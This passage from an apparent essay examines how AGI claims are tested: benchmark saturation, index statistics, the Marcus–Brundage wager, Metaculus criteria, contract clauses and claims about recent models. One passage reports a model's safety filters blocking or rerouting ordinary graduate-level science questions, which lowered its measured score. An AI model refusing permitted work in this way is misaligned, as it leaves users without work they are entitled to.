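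In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) write that most benchmarks test "closed worlds", where someone has already specified the problem. People often show intelligence when goals conflict or information is incomplete. Fletcher and Khan treat good benchmark results as necessary but insufficient evidence for AGI, which seems about right. A system that fails clear, fair questions that most adults can answer doesn't match people across most tasks, but a system that passes may still do badly on problems nobody has specified.

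The argument that no finite test can cover everything would also apply to tests of people. A driving test lasts under an hour and covers a few streets, but it is useful because people who can drive on those streets can usually drive on others. Raji and colleagues could reply that we know this from long experience with human drivers and have much less experience with machines. Sanghi and Dowe's program supports that reply, because it got average IQ scores but could do almost nothing else. The disagreement is therefore partly empirical. If scores on one set of tests predict how systems do on new and quite different tasks, the tests measure more than the ability to do those particular tests.

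### When flawed tests agree

Epoch AI combines several dozen benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that each model has one ability C and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which controls how sharply scores rise with ability:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer program finds the values that best fit all the known scores together. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2. A model with an ability of 140 should score 27% on it, and one with an ability of 150 should score 73%. Fitting all the scores together lets Epoch compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. Epoch set the scale's arbitrary units by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the scale has no meaningful zero and no score that marks AGI.

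The index is good evidence of progress even though each benchmark has a fault. A wrong answer key in a physics test and leaked solutions in a programming test are unlikely to favour the same model by the same amount. If a model scores well above its predecessor on dozens of tests by different people, it is probably better at most of the things those tests cover.

How much the agreement is worth depends on whether the tests have faults in common. Suppose each test's error has a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of k tests then has an error of

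10 × √(r + (1 − r)/k)

where r is the correlation between the errors of any two tests. With 25 tests and no correlation, the error falls to 2 points. With a correlation of 0.25, it is 5.3 points, and no number of further tests could bring it below 5.

We should expect some correlation between benchmark scores because developers optimise for many of the same well-known tests, and most of these are short, well-specified problems with answers that a program can check. A model could improve on all of them and still be unable to remember last week's work, as GPT-5's profile of ten abilities showed. The index is therefore strong evidence of progress on the kind of task that benchmarks contain, but it doesn't resolve Raji and colleagues' objection about the tasks that all benchmarks leave out.

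### How fast hard tests saturated

Mathematicians designed FrontierMath Tier 4 to resist AI for a long time, with problems that could take an expert weeks. The table tracks the record scores on it. The scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, Epoch AI, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* and Vellum.

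| Date | Model | Score | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | original |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | original |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | corrected |

Part of the jump between March and June came from Epoch's corrections. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 problems. If all 18 were among the 31 that Epoch left unchanged, its score on those 31 would be 58%. Even so, AI models went from solving almost none of Tier 4 to solving almost all of it in about a year.

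Humanity's Last Exam was meant to be the final academic test of its kind. Leading models scored below 10% when it came out in January 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 37.5% that November. Progress on one hard test doesn't guarantee progress on another. In OpenAI's launch tables for Astra, the model scored higher than every rival on Tier 4 but lowest on Humanity's Last Exam.

Astra's result on Tier 4 shows that a machine can answer research-level questions that have a definite answer, and it refutes predictions that this would take decades. But the format leaves out much of what mathematicians do. A model submits a short program that returns the answer, such as a number or a formula, and doesn't have to prove that the answer is right. Someone else has also chosen the question and knows that it can be solved. On the open problems that Adamczewski and Bloom selected, which required a complete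 proof, the same model scored 3%.

A saturated test also hides differences between the top systems. With Anthropic's own agent, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were only 4.2 points apart on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On the harder version 3.0, Terminal-Bench reports scores of 33.8% and 21.1%, a gap of 12.7 points. A reader who saw only the version 2.1 scores might mistake a lack of hard tasks for a lack of progress. Vals AI has stopped running version 2.1 on new models.

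Low scores on a replacement test are just as easy to misread, because test designers usually pick tasks that current models fail. The best systems will therefore start near the bottom however capable they are.

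## Who should set the criteria, and where should the burden of proof lie?

Companies launching a model tend to quote the tests it passes, while test designers look for tasks that models fail. Suppose there are ten reasonable tests of general ability, and a system has an independent 30% chance of passing each. A believer who sees the results before choosing a test has a 97% chance of finding one the system passed (1 − 0.7¹⁰), and a sceptic is almost certain to find one it failed. Both can do this without lying or even realising it. If they agree on a single test beforehand, the system has a 30% chance of passing, and the result could go against either of them.

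Criteria also have to be clear enough to apply. *2025 in AI predictions* grades forecasts that people made about that year. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human. The grader called this "mostly false" but complained that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to judge. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that by the end of 2025 his company would have AGI, which he defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. The grader marked that simply false. Taelin's definition of AGI is far too narrow, but it allowed the grader to reach a clear answer.

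Even careful forecasters can find their own wording hard to apply. The blog Planned Obsolescence published a set of predictions in January 2026. By March, its numerical prediction about time horizons was clearly too cautious. It had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Its author later decided that this prediction had failed too, then found the question more ambiguous than it had seemed.

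### The Marcus-Brundage wager

On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, took their tasks from lists that Marcus had proposed in 2023 and 2024, so a sceptic wrote the criteria and an optimist accepted them. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten things by the end of 2027:

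1. Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and answer questions about it.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without making anything up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
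7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms.
10. Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even (20,000/22,000). In January 2025, the 54 people who had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

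Judges whom both men accept will decide the bet, and may take months to do so. Using ten completely separate systems for the tasks isn't allowed, though some tailoring is. A task counts as achieved if someone could get it done with roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, so Brundage won't lose just because nobody tried. The two men left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, to avoid betting on robotics. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the last task, they limited it to proofs that build on existing libraries of formal mathematics, and proposed a pass mark of 20 papers out of 20.

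Brundage can't reach eight successes unless AI produces a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery. Even if AI had an independent 90% chance at each of the other seven tasks, it would have only a 48% chance of completing them all. One reader objected that these three feats go well beyond AGI because very few people could do any of them, which seems right. Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but a machine could match most adults and Brundage would still lose the bet.

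Nobody seems to have published an authoritative count of how many of the wager's tasks have been met. Public evidence is strongest for new games, because several models have nearly completed ARC-AGI-3, and for formal proofs, because OpenAI has released many. But ARC-AGI-3 consists of small grid games, while the wager's task covers "almost any" video game, and OpenAI chose which proofs to release. Chatbots can discuss novels and draft obituaries and legal briefs, but the wager requires them to do so without making anything up. If a model made up one fact in 50, an obituary with 40 facts would be free of errors less than half the time. The code task looks unmet, since OpenAI's agents still fail at most of its researchers' longer tasks. The recent mathematical results are the best candidates for a great discovery, but judges would have to decide whether any shifted a paradigm.

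A generous judge might therefore count six or seven tasks as met, but a strict one might count none, because nobody appears to have run the tests as the wager specifies. In 2025 Marcus predicted that no single system would complete more than four by the end of that year.

### Metaculus's two AGI questions

Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, asks when two kinds of general AI will arrive. Each question requires a single system to meet four criteria:

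| | "Weakly general" AI | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a typed Turing test good enough for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on a robust set of Winograd sentences | Average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each |
| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, from images of the pages | Solve 90% of interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS |
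| Game or physical task | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions |
| Median forecast, July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The criteria for weakly general AI are now outdated. The question opened in January 2020, after language models had passed 90% on the standard Winograd collection, and the Loebner Prize ended later that year. The SAT criterion allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. This was a sensible guard against contamination, but a model trained on much of the web has probably exceeded that limit, so it could fail however good it was at mathematics.

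According to Blockchain News' *Metacalculus Bet Update*, the business professor Ethan Mollick claimed that AI had met every criterion except the Atari game. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd sentences and GPT-4 with the SAT. But the question requires a single system, and these are three different models. A newer model might well pass all three tests, but someone would have to test it.

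In December 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was October 2026. It is now almost two years later than that, even though models have improved greatly. The most likely explanation is that forecasters are now mainly guessing when somebody will run an official test that includes a 1984 video game. Anyone who quotes the median as a forecast of general intelligence is misreading it.

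The harder Metaculus question has problems too. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies its criteria, requires a system to pass the long Turing test "reliably". But under the full Metaculus wording, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, a single demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators think the test was well designed. A system could also fail the Ferrari criterion, like the coffee test, simply because its robot hands are poor.

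Setting criteria in advance also locks in any mistakes in them. Marcus and Brundage dealt with one such mistake by publishing a clarification well before the deadline. This is a reasonable way to correct a criterion, as long as the people changing it don't yet know whom the change will help.

### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

Under OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft, a large amount of money depended for several years on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it.

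OpenAI's charter definition was too vague to settle such a dispute. The 2023 agreement instead used the $100 billion profit criterion. The Information reported in December 2024 that this figure was the maximum owed to OpenAI's earliest investors. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent expert panel would verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The published terms didn't include the panel's membership or the test it would use.

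On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April, they replaced the terms that had depended on them. Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI both state that Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap.

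Neither statement mentions the AGI clause by name. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both infer from the wording that the clause no longer applies. They are probably right, since the licence and the payments now have fixed dates. Some later articles still describe the panel as in force, but it has nothing obvious to decide under the April terms. When Greg Brockman said in September that he believed Astra was AGI, no licence or payment seems to have depended on whether he was right.

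A panel could have assessed intelligence directly, which an accountant checking profits could not. But without a published test, outsiders would have had to trust the panel's verdict.

### Who pays for tests and who sees the questions

Independent testers need money, and the AI companies that can provide it have a strong interest in the results. Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. It disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, except a set that Epoch held back, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said in January 2025 that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and admitted that Epoch should have pushed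 harder to be open.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, and GPT-5.4 Pro later did better on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had never seen. But readers of the original announcement didn't know about OpenAI's access, so they couldn't take it into account. Epoch now says how many problems OpenAI can see, which made the later comparison possible.

ARC Prize also takes donations from AI companies. According to its testing policy, it discloses every donor, gives donors no access to hidden tasks, and excludes staff and board members from decisions about companies they have an interest in. It publishes results within 30 days of a model's release or, if the model is already public, within 30 days of finishing the test. Three academics review the policy, including Melanie Mitchell, who wrote about fallacies about AI progress.

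Published rules also let outsiders notice when practice seems to differ from them. The policy caps the cost of a single run on semi-private tasks at $10,000, but every Astra run on ARC-AGI-3 described earlier cost more than $17,000. ARC Prize may have added the cap later or made an exception, but the policy doesn't mention any exceptions.

One of ARC Prize's rules caused a dispute in June 2026. ARC Prize sends its semi-private questions through companies' systems only if the companies agree to keep no data. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that month and required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic called this a safety requirement and said it needed the data to catch new kinds of attack. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its private tests and said it would publish results if it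 could test the model without handing over the questions.

Both positions were reasonable. Someone planning a cyberattack may spread it over many innocent-looking requests, and a company can't connect those requests if it has deleted them. But once a company has stored a hidden question, the tester has to trust it not to train on that question. ARC Prize seems to have been right to refuse, because exposed questions can't be made secret again, while the test could still be run later.

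The dispute appears to have ended with ARC Prize running the tests. *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026) records that Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June and restored it on 1 July with the 30-day rule still in force. After customers complained, Anthropic announced a new safeguard system alongside Fable 5.1 in September (Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*). In the meantime, eligible customers can choose to have no data kept when they use Fable models for internal business. The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs* suggested that this could reopen evaluations the rule had blocked.

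By late November, ARC Prize listed Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. These are probably semi-private results, because the list's scores for Claude Opus 5 match the semi-private ones in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). OpenAI's launch table for Astra included the same 98.5% score, which suggests the tests were done by early September. Neither ARC Prize nor Anthropic seems to have published the terms of the tests. The list has no ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5, although The Decoder reported in July that ARC Prize put models of its class at around 20%.

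Even testers who accepted Anthropic's terms had trouble measuring the model, because its safety filters blocked some questions or passed them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% on a test of graduate-level science, ranking it second, when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions. Counting those questions as failures lowered the score to 55.56% and the rank to 94th. Financially independent testers can still depend on the developer for access to the model.

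### When waiting for proof is too costly

The burden of proof usually falls on people who claim that a system is AGI. Mike Knoop of ARC Prize took this position on Astra when he wrote that the evidence was still lacking. This seems fair for a claim of achievement, because the company making it can run whatever tests it likes, and further tests will soon support the claim if it is true.

Safety researchers object to applying the same rule to dangerous abilities, because the first conclusive proof that a model can break into well-defended computer systems might be a successful attack. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, called this an "evidence dilemma" in January 2025. Early action may prove unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people unprepared.

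OpenAI restricted work on its unreleased model Astra without proof that it had reached the "critical" level for cyber abilities in the company's safety framework. That level roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security controls. It classified Astra as critical on 1 September. Anthropic reasoned similarly about Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, attributing a risk judgement to its "increased uncertainty" after incidents during cybersecurity tests.

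These two standards are compatible, because deciding whether to believe a claim is different from deciding whether to take precautions. Let p be the probability that a system has some ability. Acting as if it does has a cost C if it doesn't, and failing to act has a cost L if it does. Acting has the lower expected cost when

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose an editor thinks that wrongly announcing AGI would be nine times as bad as announcing it late. The formula gives a threshold of 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. Suppose a safety team thinks that releasing a model able to carry out serious attacks would be 50 times as bad as restricting a harmless one. Its threshold is 1/(1 + 50), or about 2%. If both put the probability at 10%, the editor should wait, but the team should restrict the model.

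Critics of the precautionary standard reasonably object that nobody can completely rule out an ability. Under the formula, a large enough imagined harm justifies action at almost any probability. Restrictions also have drawbacks, including for people who would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Developers can reduce this problem by saying beforehand what result would be reassuring enough. For example, if a model fails all 300 independent attempts at an attack, its underlying success rate is very probably below 1%, since a model that succeeded 1% of the time would fail all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). That limit applies only to the set-up tested, and ARC-AGI-3 showed that a better harness can raise a model's success rate several times over.

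A precaution is also weak evidence that the ability exists. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having "high" cyber ability, one level below critical, as a precaution. Citing this as proof of the ability would use a result from the low standard of proof where the high one applies. A company might welcome the mistake, because a warning that its model may be dangerously capable also advertises the model.

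The formula also supports having outsiders set the threshold for precautions. A company bears much of the cost of an unnecessary restriction through lost sales, while most of the damage from an attack falls on other people. If the safety team's company counted only a tenth of that damage, its threshold would rise from 2% to about 17% (1/(1 + 5)). It would then release a model it thought had a 10% chance of being able to carry out serious attacks.

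## Has any system met the proposed tests?

Since 2023, researchers, executives and commentators have repeatedly announced that AGI has arrived or is beginning. None of them combined a definition of AGI with a pass mark set beforehand and results for everything the definition covers. Some of their critics also haven't said clearly what result would change their minds.

### From GPT-4 to o3

In March 2023 Microsoft researchers led by Sébastien Bubeck, who had early access to GPT-4, published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", which described the model as an early and incomplete version of AGI. Krakauer credits them with making the claim explicit and showing that GPT-4 could solve new tasks in mathematics, programming, medicine and law. They took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by psychologists, which included reasoning, planning and learning from experience.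 Much of their evidence consisted of examples they had devised and judged themselves, and outsiders couldn't repeat them on the same early version of the model.

GPT-4 fell short of that definition in at least one respect, because it couldn't learn from experience after training. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave it zero for storing memories and 27% overall. Krakauer also cites Chollet's argument that developers can make a system skilled at a task just by giving it enough training data. This objection is weaker for newly invented tasks than for public exams, though a new task can still resemble thousands of old ones.

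Later that year, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig went further and said AGI was already here. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it can attempt an open-ended range of requests. Human abilities don't all depend on language, since some people who lose their speech to brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. He may be right about machines, but attempting any request is a very low bar, because a system could do that and still do nearly everything badly.

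The economist Tyler Cowen declared OpenAI's o3 to be AGI when it came out in April 2025. He offered no test, but invited readers to ask it lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. A day later he said he didn't mind if others preferred not to call it AGI. Within a week ARC Prize reported that o3 had solved about 3% of ARC-AGI-2, on which human testers averaged 60%.

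A critic of Cowen's claim also played hangman with o4-mini, a smaller model OpenAI released alongside o3. The model said its word had no B, but the word turned out to be "butterfly". Someone else played the same game with it without trouble. Whether o4-mini could play hangman therefore depended on whether it had to succeed once or every time, and much of the argument since then has been about that difference.

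### The *Nature* essay

In February 2026 the journal *Nature* published an essay by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who between them work in philosophy, linguistics and data science. They concluded that current language models already have general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the definition they start from, and Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains how they apply it. Their argument is roughly this:

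1. A generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can.
2. No individual can do every such task, and even experts make mistakes. General intelligence therefore requires strong performance in many fields, without perfection or complete coverage.
3. People judge each other's intelligence from behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head. No single test settles the matter, but evidence accumulates.
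4. Language models hold conversations, reach gold-medal standard in olympiads and solve doctoral-level problems in several fields. They may not have made revolutionary discoveries, but hardly any people have.
5. Anyone who accepts this evidence from a person should accept it from a machine.

Chen and his co-authors also answer several objections by comparing machines with people. When critics object that models make things up, they reply that people have false memories. They answer the objection that models have no body by saying that nobody thought Stephen Hawking less intelligent because he could hardly move. Models also need far more examples than a child does, to which they respond that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year.

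The philosopher Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, noticed that the essay's standard changes. The essay first defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but later calls it "an anthropocentric bias" to require a body, even though some human cognitive tasks involve movement. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a related complaint, that the essay slips from general intelligence to AGI.

This matters most for memory. GPT-5 scored zero on storing new memories, which rules out a good deal of ordinary work. David Duffy, another commenter, compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have trouble forming new memories, and says such people are still generally intelligent. He is probably right about them, but someone with severe Korsakoff's syndrome would struggle to learn a new job unaided. A machine with the same gap could be intelligent in the sense of the essay's later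 steps and still not match people across most tasks. The chess comparison has a similar limit. It holds for what a system can do today, but an employer who needs someone to learn a new procedure quickly cares whether that takes one example or a million.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, disputes the third step. He says a shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, unless the shopper knows that many people have been working hard on convincing imitations. Similarly, knowing that a human brain produced an answer is relevant evidence of how much intelligence the answer shows. He adds that an enormous table of stored answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the essay's approach to functionalism, which defines a mind by what it does.

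Maudlin's table is a good objection if the question is what "intelligent" means, but it matters less to someone who wants to know what a machine can do. Legg and Hutter were willing to call such a table intelligent. Maudlin's point about evidence is more useful, because abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines, as Sanghi and Dowe's IQ-test program showed.

### Reliability under novelty

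*Nature* also published a short reply to the essay. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give a longer version in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say that AGI originally meant flexible competence that carries over to new situations, and that Chen and his co-authors can claim success only by redefining it as good performance on benchmarks.

The history partly supports Quattrociocchi and colleagues. Goertzel and Pennachin's definition required a system to handle problems unknown to its makers. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite Legg and Hutter's formula as having robustness at its core, and that formula adds up rewards, so an agent can do very badly in some environments and make up for it in others.

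Their best evidence comes from studies in which conditions changed or information was missing. In medical tests, models kept giving correct answers when key inputs were missing, which suggests they weren't using those inputs. Small changes to the questions also made their answers unstable. In another study, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. They often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently.

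An overall score can hide this kind of weakness. Suppose two systems take a test on which one problem in ten is of an unfamiliar kind, and then do a job in which half the problems are. The numbers are invented:

| | Familiar problems | Unfamiliar problems | Score on the test | Success in the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| System B | 99% | 59% | 95% | 79% |

The overall test result doesn't distinguish the two systems, but an employer using them would soon notice a difference. Reporting the results on unfamiliar problems separately would show that difference before either system was put to work.

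Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that behaving like a person provides "no insight" into whether a machine has judgement or generalises reliably. This goes too far, because their own evidence is behavioural. The researchers found the faults by removing inputs, rewording questions and including cases where the right response was to be unsure. Consistently passing checks like these would be evidence of judgement and reliable generalisation.

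A fair check would also put people through the same changes, because people do worse in unfamiliar conditions too. If rewording the questions lowered doctors' scores by 10 points and a model's by 12, it would be odd to conclude that only the model lacked general intelligence. On Daily Nous, a commenter called nikolasdi suggests a similar comparison. A philosophy professor can say roughly which of her answers are likely to be wrong, and her mistakes probably follow that pattern. A tester could ask both the professor and a model to rate their confidence in each answer and see whose ratings better predict their errors.

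The economic evidence in the reply is weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite badly outdated 2023 studies of which tasks AI could automate. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. But that forecast covers a whole economy, so slow adoption would keep the figure low however capable the machines were.

Results since February partly support both sides. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would have predicted the leading models' failure on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games in March, but not Astra's success on them in September. Astra still seems to handle uncertainty poorly, though. Live Science reports that its hallucination rate was 4.2% in OpenAI's tests and 51% in Artificial Analysis's, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests must count different things, but 51% is hard to reconcile with good judgement about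 uncertainty.

Chen and his co-authors seem right that success across many tasks is the same kind of evidence for machines as for people. But it supports fewer conclusions about machines, because with people we already know which abilities go together and how well they hold up when conditions change. Reliability in unfamiliar situations can also be measured through behaviour, but most published scores don't show it.

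### Brockman and Huang on Astra

Huang and Brockman had both made claims about AGI earlier in 2026. In March, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. According to R&D World, he had in mind an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, points out that recent research papers had concluded that AGI had not been achieved. A system could meet Huang's standard with one lucky app while failing at most of what an ordinary employee does.

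Around the same time, Brockman said he was "70 to 80% there" on whether AGI had arrived. He expected it within a couple of years and said its abilities would be uneven, but that at a minimum it would be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer.

At Astra's launch, he welcomed reporters to the "AGI era", and one asked whether this was a formal declaration. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), he replied that AGI was no longer tied to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission or a spiritual concept. Business Standard notes that OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials.

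Brockman's earlier standard is much easier to test than a spiritual concept, and Astra doesn't clearly meet it. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether an agent can complete business workflows across several applications, and 59.3% on the professional tasks in Agents' Last Exam. These would be poor results for a system that could do almost any computer task. But it's hard to say how poor without office workers' scores on the same tasks, because a low score on a test that most professionals fail wouldn't show that Astra was below their level.

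Huang's statement on 6 September was blunter. He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller's company, Crusoe, built the data centre there where OpenAI trained Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and held $99 billion in shares of its customers. TechSpot thought both of Huang's declarations that year sounded like attempts to sell chips. His financial interest doesn't make the claim false, but it's a good reason to want independent evidence, and he offered none.

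Marcus replied within hours that there was "no evidence and no definitions" and accused Huang of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), Marcus accepted that Astra had made important advances in areas such as programming but thought it fell short of conventional definitions of AGI.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus in turn of moving the goalposts. Marcus helped write the ten-ability definition, but he answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage, several of which Forrester says look more like tests of superintelligence. Forrester is right about the difficulty but wrong about the timing, because Marcus made the bet in December 2024, before the ten-ability definition came out, and so was returning to an older standard. Marcus could have made a stronger case by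 scoring Astra against both.

### Claims since September

In November, the business professor Ethan Mollick tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, he defines AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer, and calls Fable "almost" AGI. He admits that his definition leaves out the physical world, dealing with other people and most whole jobs.

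Mollick's evidence is a series of trials. Fable turned a small keyboard with light-up keys into a game console with six games at the first attempt, although there seem to be no public instructions for this. Mollick also asked it to launch a business that would make $20,000 in a year. It considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sales reps, and read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. These are impressive demonstrations, but Mollick chose the tasks and judged most of the results himself, and no expert did the same tasks for comparison. The business does have a measurable target, and by late 2027 someone could check whether it made the $20,000.

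On 22 November Elon Musk announced in a post that superintelligence, a level beyond AGI, had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* says that he named no model and gave no specific evidence. He was replying to a comment about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Two days earlier Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis.

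The original proof has more than 17 million lines of Lean. Inc. Russia reports that by 27 November Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished a series of independent technical checks, and that all the main ones had succeeded. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for the problem, had not yet officially recognised the solution. If the proof is correct, it would be among the most important results in modern mathematics, and the sceptics who doubted that AI could contribute to such a discovery were wrong. But a mathematician worked on it with Claude, so it isn't clear how much either could have done alone, and the result is evidence only about mathematics.

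Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, replied to Musk that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. This missing skill counts against a claim that machines surpass people at everything, but it can't show that a machine fails to match people at most tasks. The example is also relevant to Chollet's definition, which measures learning speed.

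VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists the Riemann proof with other recent results and says "the threshold has clearly been crossed". But it acknowledges that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter requires systems to be highly autonomous, so a large part of it is still unmet. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, which implies that he doesn't think it has arrived.

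### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September, four days after Huang's post, the AGI Society published a comparison of Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. It covers tests from Turing's imitation game to the Marcus-Brundage wager, and includes areas that chatbot benchmarks neglect, such as robots working in unfamiliar places, automated laboratories and Waymo's crash rates relative to those of human drivers.

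Testers had run some of these tests on Astra itself. ARC Prize had tested it on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI had published its own results on computer use, programming, science and professional work. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the Society lists only "Prior GPT evidence", so the case for Astra rests on its predecessors. The Society also says other proposed dimensions of general intelligence had not been directly evaluated on Astra. Physical tests, such as the coffee test, are the clearest gap.

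An earlier model's results are reasonable evidence about a newer one when the ability rarely gets worse, as with school arithmetic. They're weaker evidence that a newer model can pass as human, because GPT-4.5's success depended heavily on its instructions, and developers may since have trained their models to sound less like people. A five-minute test on Astra would cost little, so there's little reason to rely on GPT-4.5's result instead.

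The Society also doesn't credit Astra with OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, because a different model produced it. The proof had not yet been independently checked when the Society wrote, but the Society accepts the result as relevant evidence of what OpenAI is developing.

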